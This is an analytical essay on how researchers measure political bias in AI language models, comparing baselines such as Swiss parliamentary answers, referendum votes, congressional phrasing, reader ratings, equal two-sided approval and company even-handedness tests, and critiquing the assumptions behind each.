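Forced-choice tests can misrepresent a model's political leanings. Brookings' *The politics of AI* describes an experiment from April 2023 in which researchers gave ChatGPT pairs of opposing statements and told it to reply only "Support" or "Not support". On immigration, abortion and gun sales, it gave consistent, left-leaning answers. But it replied "Not support" both when told that a universal basic income would be good policy and when told that it would be bad policy. A test that included only one of these statements would have recorded a right-leaning answer if it used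 the first and a left-leaning answer if it used the second.

Politicians can supply a midpoint that does not depend on a test's designers. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, used Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire on policy that candidates and voters fill in before elections. The study compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of the Swiss parliament. Each answer has a value: 100 for yes, 75 for rather yes, 25 for rather no and 0 for no. A model's agreement with a party is

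100 × (1 − average of (model − member)² / 100²)

where the average covers 67 questions and all the party's members. If a model answers "rather yes" and a member "yes", their agreement on that question is 94. If the model answers "rather no", it is 44.

All 66 models were to the left of the parliament's average position, and they tended to agree most with the left-wing parties. Politicians and models answered the same questions, so the models can be compared directly with a human institution. The result shows bias if the average member of parliament is a fair centre, but that assumption is as open to dispute for the Swiss parliament as it is for Congress.

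### Real decisions instead of principles

Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums, held between March 2021 and March 2026, and asked them to vote. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly every time, so the results cover the other eight. The baseline was now each party's recommendation to voters, and the models agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right. On the questionnaire, they had agreed with the Social Democrats four percentage points more than with a centrist party called The Centre, but on the referendums they agreed with the Social Democrats 22 points less than with The Centre.

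Barmettler suggests that models accept progressive principles but become cautious when a proposal has costs. Caution alone can look like a move to the right, because left-wing parties recommend change more often. As a hypothetical example, if a left-wing party recommends Yes on 30 of 48 proposals and a centrist party on 18, a model that always answers No will agree with the left-wing party 18 times and the centrist party 30 times. Grok came close to this, voting Yes only three times and rejecting progressive and conservative proposals at nearly the same rate.

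The models may also have memorised the results. GPT-5.4's votes matched the outcome in 98% of the referendums, most of which probably appeared in its training text. Contrary to Barmettler's argument, memorisation could explain the shift to the centre. A model that repeated memorised results would agree most with whichever party most often backed the winning side, and that may well be a centrist party. The models did not do significantly worse on referendums held after their release, but there were only eight of these for some models, so a real drop could have gone undetected.

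*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) also used actual votes but found no shift to the centre. It compared models with parties' votes in three parliamentary datasets. In all three, the models came out on the progressive left and matched left and centre-left parties more closely than right-wing ones. This suggests that asking about real decisions does not alone explain the Swiss result.

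The language of the question also affected the Swiss results. Mistral's model voted Yes on 17% of the referendums in German and on 82% in Romansh, which about 60,000 people speak regularly. It refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, and counting those refusals as No would lower its Yes share in Romansh to about 48%. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages 98% of the time. A verdict on a model's politics may therefore hold in one language but not in another.

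A baseline can also have no left or right. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* had four models vote as delegates on 5,602 UN General Assembly resolutions from 1946 to 2012, then ranked 200 delegations by how closely their votes matched each model's. The United States ranked 181st for Gemini. Gemini's votes were therefore far from American foreign policy, but this doesn't clearly place it on either side of American politics, because presidents of both parties directed that policy during the period.

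### Voters, real and imitated

Researchers can avoid choosing a midpoint by asking which party's voters a model resembles. In *More human than human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) had ChatGPT answer the Political Compass without a persona, then as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. Because the answers varied, they repeated each version 100 times with the questions in random order and averaged the answers.

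ChatGPT's ordinary answers correlated at 0.96 with those it gave when imitating a Democrat and at −0.12 with those it gave when imitating a Republican. They also closely matched its imitations of a Labour supporter in Britain and a supporter of President Lula in Brazil. On 62 questions without political content, the ordinary answers strongly matched both American imitations, which suggests that the party labels alone did not cause the difference.

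The baseline was ChatGPT's own idea of each party's voters, since no real Democrats or Republicans took part. If ChatGPT imitated a Democrat by slightly exaggerating its usual answers, the correlation between the two sets of answers would be close to 1 whatever real Democrats think. In one of the study's own checks, ChatGPT answered as a member of the military, a group that leans Republican, and its answers resembled those it gave as a Democrat more than those it gave as a Republican. Motoki and colleagues treat this as further evidence of Democratic bias, but it also suggests that ChatGPT was poor at imitating people.

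Aldahoul and colleagues compared models with real survey respondents, which is firmer evidence, and found that finished models were close to strong Democrats. Calling that a bias still assumes that a fair model would be midway between the two parties' voters.

### Wikipedia and news articles

Researchers can score an AI-written encyclopedia article or news summary with the same instrument they use on the human version. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* does this with biographies of politicians. Compared with Wikipedia, Grok leans right when it writes about Republicans and, on average, hardly leans at all when it writes about Democrats. But the readers who rated Google's models as the least slanted put models from xAI, Grok's developer, among the furthest left. Both results could be right, because Grok might lean differently in biographies than in answers to policy questions.

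Treating the gap between the encyclopedias as Grok's bias assumes that Wikipedia's biographies are neutral, which Musk denies. Koch and Posztos add that they cannot tell whether other models would write biographies the way Grok does. Researchers could test this by giving several models the same sources and asking each to write the same biographies.

Xia and colleagues used a similar design for news. They had GPT-5.2 rate the slant of articles and of the summaries that three browsers' AI tools made from them. The tools differed greatly, which the overall averages don't show. The table shows how often each tool's summaries were more neutral than the articles.

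| Type of article | Edge (Microsoft) | Chrome (Google) | Comet (Perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 34% | 30% | 21% |
| Right-leaning | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| Favourable to Republicans | 53% | 40% | 31% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 24% | 24% | 20% |

Edge reduces slant the most when summaries are compared with the original articles, but it does worst when the baseline is equal treatment of left and right. The sample had about 1.2 left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one. If every summary that Edge toned down had become fully neutral, the remaining slanted summaries would include about 1.7 left-leaning ones for every right-leaning one. When the baseline is accuracy, summaries of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets score nearly the same, with the original article supporting 83% of the sentences in an average summary.

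In the study of UN votes, the same four models also labelled news articles as left, centre or right. The theory was that a model's mistakes reveal its own position. GPT's mistakes on election news mostly went to the right, while the other three models' mistakes on news about race mostly went to the left.

The way the study counts mistakes makes the result hard to interpret. Labelling a right-leaning article centrist counts as a leftward mistake, but labelling a left-leaning article centrist does not count as a rightward one. A model that labelled everything centrist would therefore appear to make only leftward mistakes. Gemini, which wrongly chose "centre" most often, had the strongest leftward score on race.

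The theory that a model's labelling mistakes reveal its own political position is also doubtful. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* reports that models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. According to Barmettler, 96% of the models in that research landed in the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass. A left-leaning model should see neutral articles as right-leaning, so either these models are not on the left in the relevant sense or their mistakes do not reveal their position.

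### The language of Congress

In a 2025 report, Rozado adapted Gentzkow and Shapiro's method for analyzing newspapers to text written by AI models. He found the 1,000 two-word phrases that most distinguished each party in congressional speeches from 2010 to 2022. He then had each model write 810 policy recommendations and 4,350 comments on public figures, and counted how often those phrases appeared.

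To compare a model's use of the phrases with a party's, he calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two texts use all the phrases in the same proportions and rises as they differ. If a phrase has the share *p* in one text and *q* in the other, and *m* is the average of the two, the divergence is

½ Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*)

where each sum runs over all the phrases. A model's score is its divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means that its language is closer to the Democrats'.

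All 20 chatbots had negative scores. Reading this as bias assumes that a neutral text would be equally close to both parties' language. Rozado gives a reason to doubt that assumption. When he tested his own left-wing and right-wing models, LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases, but RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican ones. He suggests that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" and "domestic violence" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget" and "marine corps". If so, an impartial text would also score as Democratic.

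This baseline also depends partly on the press. Rozado kept only phrases that were reasonably common in *The New York Times*, in order to remove those that nobody uses outside Congress. This filter would also exclude any Republican phrase that the newspaper avoided.

He checked the method on a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with AllSides' ratings of the outlets. He measured the press and the models in the same way but did not put them on one scale. Doing so could have shown whether ChatGPT's language is closer to the Democrats' than the language of *The New York Times* is. But the comparison would still confuse slant with genre, because the outlets were reporting news and the models were recommending policies. Having the models write news reports from the same facts would remove that problem.

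The overall ranking, which put Gemini 1.5 last, has a baseline of its own. Rozado combined phrases, policy views, sentiment towards politicians and orientation tests by converting each result to

(score − average score) / standard deviation

and averaging the four. After this step, zero means the average of the tested models. The ranking can therefore show that one model is further left than another, but not how far any of them is from neutral. Rozado also notes that a different mix of methods might produce a different order.

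### Readers' impressions

Another option is to ask people whether an answer seems slanted. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study in which the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and had Americans rate the answers. On 18 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Raters perceived about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. They found xAI's models the second most left-leaning, and Google's and DeepSeek's indistinguishable from neutral on average.

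The Democrats' ratings are the most persuasive part of this evidence. People with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against their own side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. If that explained the ratings, Democrats should have seen a slant to the right, and they didn't. Republicans still saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, so the size of the average depends on who takes part.

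Treating perceived slant as bias means assuming that readers' impressions are a sound guide. According to Harrison, Hall acknowledges that people may see a correct statement as slanted and a false one as neutral. Relying on those impressions works better for questions on which people may agree about the facts but disagree about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty. When one model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, readers saw its answer as left-leaning.

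The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance, and readers found those answers less biased and of higher quality. But an answer can seem neutral and still be useless. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the death penalty favours neither side, and both may dislike it.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray deals with useless answers by requiring that people on both sides approve of an answer as well as finding it balanced. Let *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*) be the approval that an answer *y* receives from each side of an issue, from 0 to 1. An answer is on the *Pareto frontier*, *P*, if no other possible answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

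*y*\* = arg min |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|, for *y* in *P*

Stray calls this the point of *maximum equal approval*. If small changes of wording can gradually move approval from one side to the other, the frontier will include a point where both sides approve equally. It can include only one such point, because if two answers each had equal approval from both sides, the one with less approval would not be on the frontier.

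To test the idea, the researchers chose 20 divisive American issues and collected ten questions about each from Reddit posts. Two of the ten were neutral, and the others ranged from strongly for a policy to strongly against it. Five models gave their default answer to every question. GPT-5.4 also wrote three other answers to each question, one from each side's point of view and a *balanced* one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

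The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They gave seven ratings per answer, 208,152 in all. The table shows the average approval from the more conservative and more liberal side of each issue. It also shows the number of issues on which an answer was on the frontier and the number on which it came closest to equal approval.

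| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 of 20 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 of 20 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 of 20 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 of 20 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 of 20 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 of 20 | 12 |

Liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok. The two sides approved of Grok's default answers almost equally on average, but both liked them less than the balanced answers. Grok's default answers and GPT's balanced answers are equally neutral if the only measure is the gap in approval between the two sides, but the balanced answers are far better by Stray's standard.

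Grok's answers were balanced on average but leaned toward one side on particular issues. Liberals approved of its answers more than conservatives did on abortion, affirmative action and a universal basic income, while conservatives approved more on deportation, transgender athletes and taxes on the wealthy. On school vouchers and hate speech, most of the models' default answers got higher approval from conservatives than from liberals.

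GPT's default answers had the widest gap in approval between the sides, while its balanced answers had almost none, so its lean depends heavily on its instructions. A developer could close much of the gap by asking for a short paragraph from each side.

People approved of balanced answers only slightly less than answers written from their own side. Conservatives' average approval was 0.74 for answers from their own side and 0.68 for balanced ones, and liberals' was 0.75 and 0.69. The gap was much larger on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer, and on moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Some participants objected to hearing the other side at all. One wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". When the researchers asked whether an answer was fair, instead of whether people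 approved of it, balanced answers were rated no more than about 2% lower on average.

The overall averages are more reliable than the results for single issues. On each issue, about 186 people rated each kind of answer, or 93 from each side if evenly split. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap between the sides would have a margin of error of about 0.09. Several models' gaps are smaller than that, so on some issues the answer that came closest to equal approval may have done so by chance.

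### Whether equal approval is neutrality

Stray justifies the standard on the grounds that neutrality is meant to keep the trust of people who disagree. A mediator whom only one side trusts is of little use, and Stray argues that the same is true of a source of information. Stray also draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people should choose principles without knowing what position they will hold in society. Someone who did not know which side they would be on would have a reason to want both sides' approval to count equally.

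Critics of formal equality object that treating unequal groups alike preserves the stronger group's advantage. Stray answers that equal approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one, and that the sides often disagree about which has more power. Equal weight protects minorities, but a majority may find it unfair. If 90% of people hold one view and 10% the other, each member of the minority has nine times as much influence on the neutral answer as each member of the majority. Stray accepts that approval in proportion to each side's size may sometimes be the better rule.

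The standard also assumes that both sides use the rating scale in the same way. If conservatives distrusted AI and rated every answer 0.05 lower as a result, a fair answer would get less approval from them than from liberals, and an answer with equal approval would have to favour the conservative side. The balanced answers got almost equal approval, which suggests either that there was no such difference or that a small lean in the answers cancelled it out. Asking both sides to rate a few texts about cooking or astronomy, some labelled as AI-written and others as human-written, would show whether they rate AI differently when politics is not involved.

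This baseline does not draw on any newspaper or encyclopedia, and none of the rated answers came from one. The study therefore cannot show whether Wikipedia would do better than the chatbots by the same standard.

### The companies' own tests

AI companies also publish tests of political bias, and their usual baseline is equal treatment. Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes its test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The company gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposite sides, such as one for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and one for an essay defending the Republicans'. The model counts as even-handed if it helps with both equally well. If it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, it gets a low score.

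Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. All six models are from 2025.

| Model | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic was grading its own models, but it ranked two rivals above them and published its requests and grading instructions so others could repeat the test. GPT-5, acting as a second grader, agreed with Claude's verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time. In a similar exercise with human graders, agreement was 85%. Models may agree more often because they apply the instructions more consistently, or because they learned from similar text and make the same mistakes.

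The comparison between companies is less reliable. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their developers' standing instructions, which for Claude included being even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. The graders also disagreed most about Llama. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts evading a request as unequal treatment.

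This method needs no political centre, because each answer serves as the baseline for its counterpart. But it requires that the two requests deserve the same help. When a user asks what research supports each claim, an accurate model will offer more for the one with stronger evidence, and the test could count that difference as bias.

A model could write equally good essays for Democrats and Republicans and still favour one party when someone asks a neutral question. This may be one reason why Anthropic's test and Stray's study rank models differently. Llama 4 Maverick came far behind GPT-5 in Anthropic's test, but in Stray's study it had a slightly smaller gap between the sides than GPT-5.4.

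OpenAI and Meta also test their models. The version of OpenAI's test published in March 2026 sorts questions by their ideology and by how charged they are. Stray adapted this scheme for the Reddit questions. Stray criticises all three companies' tests for considering only a liberal-conservative slant, not using human ratings and not rigorously defining terms such as "balance" and "neutrality". Stray also calls the tests proprietary, which is not true of Anthropic's. The criticism about a single scale is well founded, because opinions on labour unions and the death penalty in Stray's data had little to do with the general liberal-conservative divide. A test that sorts everything along that divide may therefore put people on the wrong side.

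### Matching the baseline to the question

| Baseline | Verdict on the models | What has to be true for it to show bias |
|---|---|---|
| Zero on orientation tests (Rozado) | Left of centre | The designers' zero is neutral, and forced choices resemble ordinary answers |
| Members of the Swiss parliament (Barmettler) | Left of the average member | The average member is a fair centre |
| Parties' advice on Swiss referendums (Barmettler) | Closest to the centre and centre-right | Agreement reflects politics and not caution or memory |
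| Imitated partisans (Motoki and colleagues) | Close to Democrats | The imitations resemble real voters, and a fair model would match neither party |
| Wikipedia biographies (Koch and Posztos) | Grok is further right on Republicans | Wikipedia's biographies are neutral |
| Original news articles (Xia and colleagues) | Summaries are less slanted | The rating model judges slant correctly |
| Language of Congress (Rozado) | Closer to Democrats | A neutral text would be equally close to both parties' language |
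| Readers' impressions (Harrison) | Mostly left-leaning | Readers can tell slant from accuracy |
| Approval from both sides (Stray) | Four of five default to a liberal lean | Both sides use the scale alike and should count equally |
| Matching requests (Anthropic) | Four of six models are nearly even | Both requests deserve the same help |

Only a few of these comparisons use the same instrument to score a model and a human institution, which is the direct way to find out whether a chatbot is more slanted than the source it might replace. Xia and colleagues use one for news summaries, Koch and Posztos for biographies, and Barmettler for members of parliament. The four AI judges in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* also rated both encyclopedias under one definition. None of these studies compares a chatbot's ordinary answer to a political question with what Wikipedia or a newspaper has published on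 it.

Stray's design could fill this gap. For each issue, researchers would show participants a passage from Wikipedia and one from a newspaper alongside the chatbots' answers, all cut to the same length and with their sources hidden. If liberals approved of the Wikipedia passages more than conservatives did, by about the same margin as for GPT's default answers, a chatbot's agreement with Wikipedia would not show that it was neutral by this standard. If both sides preferred the Wikipedia passages to the chatbots' answers, defenders of Wikipedia would have evidence that does not rely on trust in its editors.

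The choice of baseline should depend on what someone needs to know:

- *A reader deciding whether to use AI summaries* should compare them with the articles they would replace, as Xia and colleagues do.
- *A public agency that serves people of all parties* has a good reason to use approval from both sides, at least on questions of value.
- *A company that wants to help campaigners on both sides equally* can use matching requests.
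- *A researcher who wants to know which party's politicians a model sounds like* can use the language of Congress, with a recent list of phrases.
- *A developer checking whether an update has changed a model's politics* can use an orientation test, because a questionable zero point matters less when the same test measures both versions.
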